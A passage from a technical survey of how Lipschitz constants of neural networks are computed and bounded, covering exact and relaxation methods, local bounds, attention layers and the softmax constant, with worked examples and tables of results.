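Ignoring the biases is sometimes useful. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) bounds how strongly a network that predicts the state of a power grid reacts when some inputs vary and the rest stay fixed. The fixed inputs only add constants to the inputs of the first layer's neurons, as biases do. One SDP that ignores biases, with the first weight matrix restricted to the directions that vary, therefore covers every value of the fixed inputs. The paper notes that the bound may be loose.

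### Why no fast method can guarantee a close bound

Computing the constant with an algorithm that takes account of the biases is harder than Scaman and Virmaux's theorem suggests. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis proved that, unless the satisfiability problem for logical formulas can be solved in less than exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of d^c of the constant for any c below 1, where d is the length of the network's description. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one output, when input changes are measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The proof relates the problem to finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate.

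This is consistent with the factor of 1.25 that Wang and colleagues proved. Their theorem compares the SDP with the worst activation pattern, whether or not any input produces it. In the networks of Kuang and colleagues, the value for that pattern can be arbitrarily far from the true constant. An algorithm that approximates the true constant must also determine which patterns occur.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network is hard to compute even when the network has a single input. With one hidden layer of n neurons, the input line breaks into at most n + 1 pieces, and checking the slope on each is easy. In a deep network, each layer can fold the line again, which can double the number of pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that approximating the constant of a deep one-input ReLU network to within a factor smaller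 than 22/21 is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm with a guaranteed error of 4% would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

The proof starts from MAX-2SAT, the problem of choosing truth values that satisfy as many two-variable clauses as possible. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network whose depth grows in proportion to n and width in proportion to n + m. Its weights and biases are all 0, ±1 or ±2, so the hard cases do not depend on extreme weights.

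### Exact constants from mixed-integer programs

In response to their theorem, Jordan and Dimakis developed LipMIP, an algorithm that computes the exact constant over a bounded region but takes exponential time in the worst case. It solves the problem as a mixed-integer program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints with some unknowns restricted to 0 or 1. Each neuron has one such unknown, equal to 1 if the neuron is on.

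Moving the second bias of the test network to +1 makes a good example. The second neuron now switches on at x = -1, before the first. The slope is 0 up to x = -1, then -1 up to x = 0, then 2, so the constant is 2. For inputs between -10 and 10, the constraints are

-30(1 - a) ≤ 3x ≤ 30a

-9(1 - b) ≤ x + 1 ≤ 11b

and the quantity to maximise is |3a - b|. The first line forces a to be 1 when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. The second does the same for b around x = -1. The combination a = 1, b = 0, which gives LipSDP its bound of 3, would need x ≥ 0 and x ≤ -1 at once. The maximum is therefore 2.

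The numbers 30, 9 and 11 are limits on each neuron's input, which is why the method needs a bounded region. In deeper networks, the slope formula multiplies these 0-or-1 unknowns by other unknowns, and the method uses limits of the same kind to replace each product with linear constraints.

On the original test network, with both biases 0, LipMIP's program wrongly returns a maximum of 3. The combination a = 1, b = 0 now requires x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which x = 0 satisfies. Jordan and Dimakis exclude this case by requiring the network to be in general position, which for one input means that no two neurons switch at the same point. They prove that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights and biases, so randomly perturbing the biases removes the problem.

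Automatic differentiation can produce the same kind of error. The function 2x - ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) is equal to x, but both of its neurons switch at 0. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 there instead of 1. The norm of a sampled Jacobian is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant only away from such points.

LipMIP's linear objective suits input changes measured by the sum or maximum of absolute values, but not by Euclidean length. In 2024, Sbihi, Jan and Couellan proposed mixed-integer formulations with quadratic constraints in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*. Solving these formulations gives lower and upper bounds, which both equal the exact constant under certain conditions. According to Kuang and colleagues, the running time of both methods grows faster than any fixed power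 of the network's size.

A user can stop LipMIP early and still have a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis did not expect it to handle large image classifiers and recommended it mainly for measuring the error of other methods on small networks.

### Branch and bound

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan published LipBaB in 2021. It computes exact constants of ReLU networks for Euclidean length and the other p-norms, and it can cover all inputs instead of a bounded region. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extended it to every network built from continuous piecewise linear functions, including max-pooling and activation functions that sort their inputs. The algorithm keeps a list of input regions and works as follows:

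1. For a region, find the neurons that stay on or off throughout it. The others are undecided.
2. Let each undecided slope range over its whole interval, multiply the layers with interval arithmetic, and form a matrix from the largest absolute value that each entry of the Jacobian could have. The norm of this matrix is an upper bound for the region.
3. Take the region with the highest upper bound and split it at the switching point of an undecided neuron. Bound each part.
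4. If a part has no undecided neurons, its Jacobian is constant and its bound is exact. It then also serves as a lower bound for the whole network. Discard every region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound.
5. Stop when the highest upper bound equals the best lower bound.

On the test network with its second bias at +1, each neuron could initially be on or off, so the slope 3a - b lies between -1 and 3 and the upper bound is 3. Splitting at x = 0 lowers the bound to the exact constant. For positive x, the second neuron's input exceeds 1, so both neurons are on and the slope is exactly 2. For negative x, the first neuron is off and the slope is at most 1 in absolute value, so the algorithm discards that side.

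Splittgerber first checked the program on the four ReLU networks with published LipBaB results, and its results matched those to more than ten decimal places. He then trained ordinary networks on three small datasets and ran them on a desktop computer. The MaxMin activation sorts its inputs in pairs. The layer sizes start with the number of inputs, and the last column is the running time of the exact method.

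| Dataset and layer sizes | Activation | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 (Network) | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 9-16-16-1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 (Neuron) | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 (Neuron), 1.30 (Network) | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, 11-12-12-1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 (Neuron) | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 11-24-24-1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 (Neuron) | 4.23 | 377 s |
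| Bike sharing, 13-20-16-8-3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 (Network) | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

The run on the larger wine network with ReLU had not finished after 12 hours, nor had the one on the bike-sharing network with MaxMin after 24 hours. Networks with about 50 hidden neurons are therefore near the limit of this method when it has to cover all inputs. Running time depends on more than size, since the wine network with 24 hidden ReLU neurons took longer than the abalone network with 32.

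The ReLU results need care because Splittgerber mostly used LipSDP-Network, the variant that Pauli and colleagues had disproved. On two of the trained networks, its supposed upper bound is below the exact constant (1.30 against 1.74, and 5,895 against 10,802), so the error also occurs outside artificial counterexamples. The almost perfect agreement on the abalone network comes from the same variant, so it is little evidence that the valid variants are tight. In the table's only comparison of LipSDP-Neuron with an exact ReLU constant, the bound is 6% too high. For MaxMin, Splittgerber used a later extension of LipSDP-Neuron, and its bounds were 3%, 11% and 97% too high.

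Splittgerber also trained 20 ReLU networks to compute |x|. Their exact constants averaged 1.15, compared with 3.12 for the product bound and 1.62 for LipSDP. The LipSDP figure again comes from the Network variant, which never gives a higher result than the valid Neuron variant, so the average valid LipSDP bound would be at least 40% above the average exact constant.

Sampling came closer to the true constant than most of the upper bounds did. On the small wine network with ReLU, the largest Jacobian norm on a grid of five million points was 1.677, or 96% of the exact value, and took 2.7 seconds to find. Splittgerber used such values as a starting lower bound, which greatly reduced the number of regions in memory but not the number of splits.

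### Polynomial and geometric relaxations

Between LipSDP and exact search lie methods that let the user pay for a tighter bound in steps. Latorre and colleagues, who maximise a polynomial in the neurons' slopes, prove an upper bound by writing the remaining gap as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For the test network,

3 - (3a - b) = 3(1 - a) + b.

Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, neither term on the right is negative, so 3a - b is at most 3. A linear program can find the coefficients 3 and 1. In deeper networks, the polynomial multiplies slopes from different layers, and the proof needs products of constraints. For ReLU(ReLU(3x)), whose slope is 3ab,

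3 - 3ab = 3(1 - a) + 3a(1 - b).

Multiplying more constraints together gives tighter bounds, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. Latorre and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving out terms for neurons that aren't connected to each other, which helps most with convolutional and pruned networks. As long as every slope can range freely from 0 to 1, the tightest bound this method can reach is the value for the worst activation pattern, which is 3 for the test network.

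Chen, Lasserre and colleagues put the input itself into the polynomial problem in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, also from 2020. If a neuron has input v and slope s, the conditions

s(s - 1) = 0 and (s - ½)·v ≥ 0

say that s is 1 when v is positive and 0 when v is negative. The input v contains the bias, so the conditions rule out patterns that no input produces, as the constraints of LipMIP do. Chen and colleagues then relax the problem to a series of semidefinite programs of growing size. At v = 0 the slope may still be 0 or 1, so the test network with both biases at 0 again has a spurious slope of 3.

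Wang and colleagues replace on-or-off choices with unit vectors to explain why LipSDP stays close to the value for the worst activation pattern when there is one hidden layer. For the three-neuron network above, the best unit vectors point 120° apart, which on-or-off choices cannot reproduce, so the squared value is 9/8 instead of 1.

Cutting the space of these vectors in half at random and switching on the neurons on one side gives a real pattern. On average, this keeps at least 2/π of the relaxation's squared value, so some pattern keeps at least that much. This gives the factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25. In the three-neuron network, every cut separates one vector from the other two, and the resulting pattern reaches the maximum of 1. When the size of an input change is its largest absolute coordinate, the corresponding factor is Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783.

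None of these relaxations gives 2 for the test network, because they all describe its slopes or the changes between two inputs. The neurons' actual outputs contain more information. Let y₁ = ReLU(3x) and y₂ = ReLU(x). A ReLU output is either 0 or equal to its input, so y₁² = 3x·y₁ and y₂² = x·y₂. It is also never negative and never less than its input, so y₁y₂ ≥ x·y₁ and y₁y₂ ≥ 3x·y₂. Using each of the last two facts three times,

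(y₁ - 3y₂)² = y₁² + 9y₂² - 6y₁y₂ ≤ 3x·y₁ + 9x·y₂ - 3x·y₁ - 9x·y₂ = 0.

So y₁ = 3y₂ for every input, f(x) = 2y₂, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. If the second bias is -1, the inequalities change and the proof correctly fails.

Each of these facts concerns the network at one input, but a Lipschitz bound compares it at two. A method that uses these facts therefore has to describe the network twice, once for each input. *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) presents a method based on two such descriptions.

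### Narrowing the slopes in a region

A more common way to use the biases is to compute a local bound. In a bounded region, each neuron's input stays within some range, and a ReLU neuron needs the full slope interval from 0 to 1 only if that range contains 0. The slope interval can also be narrower for smooth activation functions. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42.

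LipSDP accepts a separate slope interval for each neuron. When both ends of the interval are 1, the slope restriction becomes

(Δy - Δv)² ≤ 0,

which forces the neuron's output to change by exactly as much as its input. Between x = 1 and x = 5, both neurons of the test network are on, with the second bias at 0 or at -1. Let a and b again be the changes in their outputs. With the same weight t on both restrictions, the matrix condition requires that

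ρΔx² - (a - b)² + t(a - 3Δx)² + t(b - Δx)² ≥ 0

for all Δx, a and b. The smallest ρ that achieves this is 4/(1 - 2/t). At t = 200, the bound is 2.01, and it approaches the exact value of 2 as t grows without ever reaching it. A solver will therefore report a number slightly above 2.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) presents a faster method that uses no SDP. It splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant, a step that control engineers call a loop transformation. It then bounds the two parts separately and adds the results. For the test network with its second bias at -1, on the region from 0.5 to 1.5, the first neuron is on throughout, so its output is 3x with no remainder. The second neuron may switch, and its output is ½(x - 1) + ½|x - 1|. The linear parts have slope 3 - ½ = 2.5 and the remainder adds at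 most ½, so the bound is 3, which is exact. Without narrowed intervals, the same technique gives 3.24, as Combettes and Pesquet's formula does.

The quality of a local bound depends on how well one can bound the range of each neuron's input. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the algorithm that Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in October 2025, gets these ranges from Lipschitz bounds on the earlier layers. For a ball of radius r around a chosen input, it goes through the network one layer at a time:

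1. Compute each neuron's input at the centre of the ball.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant of the map from the network's input to that one neuron's input, using the slope intervals already found for earlier layers.
3. Multiply this bound by r. The neuron's input cannot move further than that from its value at the centre, which gives its range and so its slope interval.
4. Summarise the layers so far in a matrix, which Xu and Sivaranjani call the messenger matrix, and pass it to the next layer.
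5. At the last layer, compute the bound for the whole network.

Step 2 uses a generalised version of the LipSDP theorem, which applies to any group of consecutive layers and any choice of their inputs and outputs.

Suppose the ball is centred at x = 3 with radius 2, and the second bias of the test network is -1. The neurons' inputs are 9 ± 6 and 2 ± 2, so neither neuron switches off inside the ball. The local bound is therefore 2, and the output stays within 7 ± 4. If a further ReLU neuron takes f(x) - 2 as its input, that input stays within 5 ± 4, so the neuron is on throughout the ball. With the global bound of 3, the range would be 5 ± 6, and the neuron could be on or off. Narrow intervals in early layers thus lead to narrow intervals in later ones.

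Computing time grows linearly with depth because the algorithm solves one small problem per layer instead of one large SDP. A variant, ECLipsE-Gen-Local-CF, replaces these small problems with closed-form formulas and needs no SDP solver. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional SDP methods, and tighter bounds than global methods give.

Anyone implementing the algorithm for leaky ReLU should compute the coefficients from their definitions. With slopes α and β, the restriction is pΔv² - 2mΔvΔy + Δy² ≤ 0, where p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2. If negative inputs are multiplied by 0.1, then p = 0.1 and m = 0.55. The paper's printed formulas instead give p = 0.55 and m = 0.505, and with those values the inequality fails for every nonzero change.

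Splittgerber measured how much the exact Lipschitz constant decreases as the input region shrinks. He used the MaxMin wine network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons and let each of the 11 inputs vary within an interval centered at 0.

| Range of each input | Exact local constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| ±0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| ±0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| ±1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

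Using the smallest region lowers the constant by 22%, so on this network even an exact local bound is only modestly lower than an exact global one. It also cuts the running time by a factor of more than 70, which makes exact computation practical for regions of this size.

The certified radius also cannot exceed the radius of the region, so a smaller region limits it. At x = 3 in the network with the second bias at -1, no choice of ball certifies more than the 2.33 that the global constant gives, although the decision boundary is at distance 3. The bound uses the steepest slope in the ball for the whole distance to the boundary, but the slope is 3 only on the last third.

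## Attention layers and how to normalise them, from 2020

The methods described so far rely on activation functions whose slopes lie in a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1 for ReLU. Attention layers have no such interval, because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. In 2020, researchers began to study how this affects Lipschitz bounds.

### How self-attention works

A self-attention layer takes a sequence of n vectors, known as tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or part of a word, and in an image model for a patch of the picture. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices, which gives it a query, a key and a value. It then computes the i-th output as follows:

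1. Take the inner product of query i with every key, and divide each result by the square root of the number of coordinates in a key. This gives n scores.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Multiply each value by its weight and add them up.

Each output is therefore a weighted average of the values, and the tokens determine the weights. This standard form is called dot-product attention. Most layers run several copies of it, known as heads, and combine their outputs with one more matrix.

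An attention layer maps one sequence of tokens to another. Unless stated otherwise, the size of a change to a sequence is the Euclidean length of all its tokens' changes stacked into one vector.

### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021, first released in 2020) that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

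An example with two tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers x and r, and let all three matrices equal 1. The query of the first token is x, so its scores are x² for itself and xr for the other token. At x = 0 both scores are 0, however large r is, so both weights are ½ and the first output is r/2.

Now let x rise slightly. The score of the second token rises at rate r, which moves weight towards it at rate r/4, and each unit of weight that moves changes the output by r. The first token's own value also changes, which adds ½. The slope is

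r²/4 + ½.

For r = 10 the slope is 25.5, and for r = 100 it is 2,500.5. With r = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises the first output from 5 to 7.32.

With more tokens, their variance replaces r²/4 and can be arbitrarily large. The proof covers every p-norm. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not help in general, because some token still has a query of zero. As a check, Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent to maximise the Jacobian norm of a trained layer over its inputs, and the norm kept growing.

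AutoLip's failure to give a finite bound for attention is therefore not a weakness of the method. One can get a finite bound by restricting the inputs to a bounded region, where dot-product attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant, or by changing how the layer computes its scores. Kim and colleagues changed the scores, objecting that a bound for a region depends on the region's size, which differs from layer to layer.

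### L2 attention

In L2 attention, the score of token j for token i is the negative squared distance between query i and key j, divided by a constant. Tokens whose keys are nearest the query get the most weight.

This change alone is not enough. Suppose the query matrix is 2, the key matrix is 1, and the tokens are r and 3r. The first token's query is 2r, exactly halfway between the keys r and 3r, so both weights are ½ for any r. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is ½ - r², which is again unbounded.

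Kim and colleagues therefore require the query and key matrices to be equal. Each token's query then equals its own key, so its distance to itself is 0 and no distant token can tie with it. For two tokens a distance d apart, with matrices equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token peaks at about 1.30 when d is 1.4. The slope then falls back towards 1 as d grows, because the weight of a distant token shrinks like e^(-d²), faster than d² grows.

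The proof turns this into a bound for n tokens. Take the average squared distance from one token to all the others, using the attention weights. This average is at most c, the solution of

c · e^(c+1) = n - 1.

The worst case places all the other tokens at the same distance. Because c grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of n, the final bound grows like log n if the size of a change is its largest coordinate, and like √n · log n for Euclidean length. (The theorem also needs an extra multiplication by a matrix built from the query weights.) For one head, one-dimensional tokens and all matrices equal to 1, the bounds are:

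| Tokens | c | Bound, largest coordinate | Bound, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.63 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 4.42 | 18.7 | 591 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.47 | 42.9 | 42,900 |

Kim and colleagues tested how tight these bounds are in this simplest setting. For sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens, they searched for the input with the largest Jacobian norm, starting from 50 random points each time. For the largest-coordinate norm, the largest values found grew with log n at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it. The bound's logarithmic growth is therefore probably right, though its constant factor may be loose. For Euclidean length, the largest values found also seemed to grow only like log n, far more slowly than the bound. They could not tell whether the search had missed inputs with larger Jacobian norms or the bound's factor of √n is unnecessary.

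They wanted a bound so that they could build invertible networks. A residual block is invertible if the layer inside it has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so they divided L2 attention by its bound. They then trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with a fixed learning rate. The table shows the test loss (lower is better).

| Layers | Dot-product | L2, equal matrices | L2 divided by its bound |
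|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 12 | did not train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | did not train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

The constraint lowers accuracy in shallow models, but extra layers recover most of the loss. Models with dot-product attention can train at greater depth with a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule, but Kim and colleagues found that training them stably this way reduced performance.

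### LipschitzNorm

*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) keeps the dot product but rescales the scores. Scaman and Virmaux had introduced SeqLip in 2018.

Their analysis covers any attention layer that computes m outputs as weighted averages of n inputs. When the inputs change, an output changes for two reasons: the vectors in the average move, and the weights shift. The derivative has one part for each, and its norm is at most

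‖P‖_F + √2 · (length of the longest input) · (steepness of the scores).

Here P is the m-by-n matrix of weights, and ‖P‖_F is its Frobenius norm. The steepness is the largest possible ratio of the change in the scores to the change in the input.

The term ‖P‖_F measures how unevenly the layer spreads its attention. It is √(m/n) if all weights are equal, and √m if each output puts all its weight on one input. When every score lies between -α and α, ‖P‖_F is at most e^α · √(m/n), so limiting the scores also limits ‖P‖_F.

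The other term multiplies the steepness by the longest input. Its printed proof wrongly bounds the squared distance from an input to a weighted average of the inputs by twice the squared length of the longest input. For the inputs 1 and -1, with almost all the weight on -1, the squared distance from 1 to the average is almost 4, not at most 2. The result still holds, because the weighted average of these squared distances is a variance, which never exceeds the squared length of the longest input. This argument also removes the factor √2.

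### A normaliser that depends on the input

Dividing the scores by a constant, such as the usual square root of the key size, does not make the layer Lipschitz. In the two-token example, dividing them by 100 lowers the slope to r²/400 + ½, but the slope is 25.5 again at r = 100.

Dasoulas and colleagues instead divide the scores by a number c(X) that grows with the input X. This adds a new source of change, since c(X) itself varies. By the quotient rule, the derivative of a normalised score has one part from the original score and one from c(X). Their theorem has three conditions, which must hold for every input:

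1. No original score exceeds α · c(X) in absolute value.
2. The length of the longest input times the steepness of the original scores is at most α · c(X).
3. The length of the longest input, times the steepness of c, times the size of the original scores is at most α · c(X)².

The layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most

e^α · √(m/n) + α√8.

Condition 1 keeps the weights from concentrating on one input. Conditions 2 and 3 bound the two terms of the quotient rule, each of which contributes α√2. The corrected variance argument reduces their sum from α√8 to 2α. Choosing α involves a trade-off, because all weights are equal at α = 0 and the bound grows exponentially at large α. Dasoulas and colleagues recommend α = 1.

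When the scores are linear, each is the inner product of an input with a fixed query. Dividing them by the Frobenius norm of the query matrix times the length of the longest input then meets all three conditions with α = 1. If there are as many outputs as inputs, the bound is e + √8 ≈ 5.55.

In a transformer the queries also depend on the input, so the scores are quadratic in the input. Let u be the Frobenius norm of the query matrix, v the length of the longest key and w the length of the longest value. LipschitzNorm divides the scores by the largest of uv, uw and vw. This meets the conditions with α = √3 and gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10.6 when m = n. In the two-token example, u, v and w all equal r at x = 0, so the divisor is r² and the slope is ¼ + ½ = 0.75 for every r.

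This normalisation makes attention flatter. If 100 tokens have queries of equal length, u is ten times the length of one query, so no normalised score exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. The largest weight in an average is then at most e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times the smallest, and the layer does little more than take a plain average. The restriction is milder for graphs, where Dasoulas and colleagues normalise over the neighbours of one node at a time. Their experiments are all on graphs.

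### Results on deep graph networks

A graph attention network, or GAT, updates each node by averaging over its neighbours with attention weights. Each layer lets information travel one step further, so tasks that depend on distant nodes need many layers. Deep GATs trained badly, and Dasoulas and colleagues traced this to exploding gradients. In a 20-layer GAT on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, the gradients of the attention weights grew to around 10⁸ within 100 rounds of training, but stayed stable with LipschitzNorm.

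The next table gives the accuracy in classifying papers on Cora and on PubMed, another citation network.

| Model | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 38.2% | 29.5% | 68.9% | 28.2% |
| with residual connections | 76.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| with LipschitzNorm | 79.4% | 69.3% | 76.4% | 67.2% |
| with both | 80.2% | 69.4% | 77.3% | 68.7% |

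LipschitzNorm restores accuracy in deep networks, but depth adds little on these tasks. A plain two-layer GAT reached 82.3% on Cora, and the best version with LipschitzNorm reached 83.1% with five layers.

Dasoulas and colleagues deleted the features of all unlabelled nodes so that networks would need more depth to gather information from further away. On Cora, the best plain GAT then had 4 layers and reached 65.3% accuracy, while the best GAT with LipschitzNorm had 11 layers and reached 75.3%. On PubMed, the best plain GAT reached 63.1% with 4 layers, and the best with LipschitzNorm reached 73.3% with 15. On CiteSeer, PairNorm, an earlier normalisation for graph networks, was slightly ahead of LipschitzNorm, with 51.7% against 50.9%. The largest gap was on artificial trees of depth 10, where the label of the root depends on information from the leaves. GAT reached 68.3% training accuracy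 with LipschitzNorm and 47.8% with PairNorm, and every other variant stayed below 25%.

The theorem does not fully explain these results. The bound for each layer is at least √8, so the product over 20 layers is more than a billion, which would allow gradients of 10⁸. The experiments show that normalised networks stay far from this worst case, but they do not measure the networks' Lipschitz constants.

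### How the constant grows with sequence length

Standard transformers do limit their attention inputs, because a normalisation layer rescales the tokens first. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, therefore studied dot-product attention on sequences of n tokens whose lengths are at most R. They proved that its Lipschitz constant on such inputs is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n ),

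where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices with the scaling of the scores. For fixed R, this bound grows like √n. Masked attention, in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, has the same bound with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1.

The square root comes from inputs where nearly all the attention goes to one token. Suppose that all matrices equal 1, one token is 10 and the other 100 are 5. For a token at 5, the scores are 50 for the token at 10 and 25 for each of the others. The softmax then puts practically all the weight on the token at 10, and every output copies it. If that token moves slightly, all 101 outputs move by the same amount, so the Euclidean length of the output change is √101 ≈ 10 times that of the input change.

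Castin and colleagues generalised this construction to show that √n growth occurs until n is exponentially large in R². They estimated the exponent to be in the hundreds or more for BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, so no practical sequence is long enough to reach that limit. But the bound is tight only in its growth with n. For 101 tokens of size at most 10, it gives 3,486. The steepest simple input has one token at 0, 50 at 10 and 50 at -10, and from it we can conclude only that the Lipschitz constant is at least 99.

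Beyond that limit the constant stops growing. Castin and colleagues call this the mean-field regime and describe the sequence as a distribution of points in space, without counting them. A calculation by Geshkovski and colleagues then gives the bound

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²),

which does not contain n. With R and both norms equal to 1, it is 29.6, and it beats the √n bound from 59 tokens on. With R = 10 it would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ tokens.

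They also let the tokens grow while n stays fixed. Except for a set of configurations with zero volume, the local constant then levels off at no more than about ‖V‖√n, because each output becomes a copy of a single token. This agrees with the two-token example, where r = 10 and x = 1 make both outputs almost exactly 10 and the norm of the Jacobian close to √2. The slope of 25.5 appears only when x is near 0.

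Normalising the tokens moves part of the difficulty into the normalisation step. Layer normalisation, the most common kind, divides each token by the spread of its coordinates, which can be close to zero. Kim and colleagues proved that it is Lipschitz, which holds only because the formula adds a small constant ε to the variance. When all coordinates of a token are equal, the slope is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001. A bound for the attention step alone therefore gives little information about the two steps together.

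### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

To compare real text with the worst case, Castin and colleagues fed BERT and GPT-2 passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset, and used power iteration to compute the norm of an attention layer's Jacobian at each passage. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly like the fourth root of the number of tokens, n. From 10 tokens to 100, the fourth root grows by a factor of 1.8 and the square root by a factor of 3.2.

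They then built artificial inputs with one outlying token and n - 1 identical ones, as in the example above, and the norm grew like √n. For BERT, these tokens were about as long as real ones. For the random GPT-2, they had to be about 3.6 times as long as real ones for the norm to grow at this rate. The artificial inputs were fed directly into the attention layer, so there may be no text that produces them.

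In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, growth could be faster than √n. Castin and colleagues explain that the length of its tokens changes with n because of the way it encodes positions. R is therefore not fixed, so the faster growth does not contradict the theorem.

They conclude that no single divisor suits every sequence length. Dividing attention by the mean-field bound would almost erase its output on short sequences. They consider dividing by the √n bound promising when the length is fixed, as in image models that split every image into the same number of patches.

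*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound from the attention weights. In the worst case, this bound grows faster than √n with n, but on 5,000 ImageNet images it was tighter than earlier bounds for every head and layer of ViT-L, an image transformer with 196 tokens per image.

The growth with n also depends on the norm used to measure changes. When every output copies one token, the Euclidean length of the change grows by a factor of √n, but the largest change in any single token does not grow. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that, under its chosen norm, attention is 1-Lipschitz if all its inputs have unit norm, which helps to bound whole transformers.

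### The Lipschitz constant of softmax

Some bounds for attention treat softmax as a separate step and multiply by its Lipschitz constant. Many papers took this constant to be 1, but Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that it is exactly ½ in every p-norm.

The proof is short. If softmax returns the weights a₁, …, aₙ, its Jacobian has aᵢ(1 - aᵢ) on the diagonal and -aᵢaⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to

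aᵢ(1 - aᵢ) + aᵢ(1 - aᵢ) = 2aᵢ(1 - aᵢ),

because the other weights sum to 1 - aᵢ. This is at most ½, and the columns have the same sums because the matrix is symmetric. The p-norm of any matrix is at most the larger of its greatest row sum and its greatest column sum, so it is at most ½ here for every p.

No constant smaller than ½ works. With two equal scores, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the weights by half as much. With more than two scores, the slope in Euclidean length approaches ½ but never reaches it as the remaining scores fall far below the top two. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* had already given ½ as an upper bound for Euclidean length, and Nair extended the bound to the other norms and rigorously proved that it is tight.

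Nair lists nine earlier papers that assumed a constant of 1, including one by Gouk and colleagues on regularisation. The bounds in these papers remain valid but are looser than necessary. A 2022 paper on certified transformers claimed a constant of ¼, which is too small, so any certificate that relies on it may be wrong.

Nair also perturbed the attention scores of trained models and measured how much the softmax output changed. The largest ratios of output change to score change were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Softmax is steepest when two tokens nearly tie for almost all the attention, so these results show that such near-ties occur in practice.

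The new constant improves the bound for the attention layer of LipsFormer, an image transformer that scales queries and keys to unit length. Nair's version of the bound removes a factor of 2 that came from the earlier estimate for softmax, but still grows with the square of the number of tokens. The new constant does not change the results of Kim, Dasoulas or Castin and their colleagues, who all work with the derivative of softmax directly.

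## Solving the semidefinite program for large networks, from 2022

LipSDP comes close to the best bound that the weights alone allow, but only for networks that a solver can handle. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues had to split very deep networks into blocks. Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to solve the semidefinite program, or something close to it, without splitting the network.

### Where the time and memory go

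The matrix in LipSDP has a row for each network input and each hidden neuron, and the program has one multiplier per hidden neuron. General SDP solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the allowed region. They need few steps, but each step requires solving a system of linear equations with one equation per multiplier. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) gives the number of operations as about A³ + A²B² for a matrix with A rows and B unknowns. With n hidden layers of m neurons, A and B are both about nm, so the count grows like n⁴m⁴. Doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16.

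Memory can become the limit before running time does. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the commercial solver Mosek on a server with 528 GB of memory. Mosek took 55 seconds for an MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons, but ran out of memory on a small convolutional network whose matrix has 4,021 rows.

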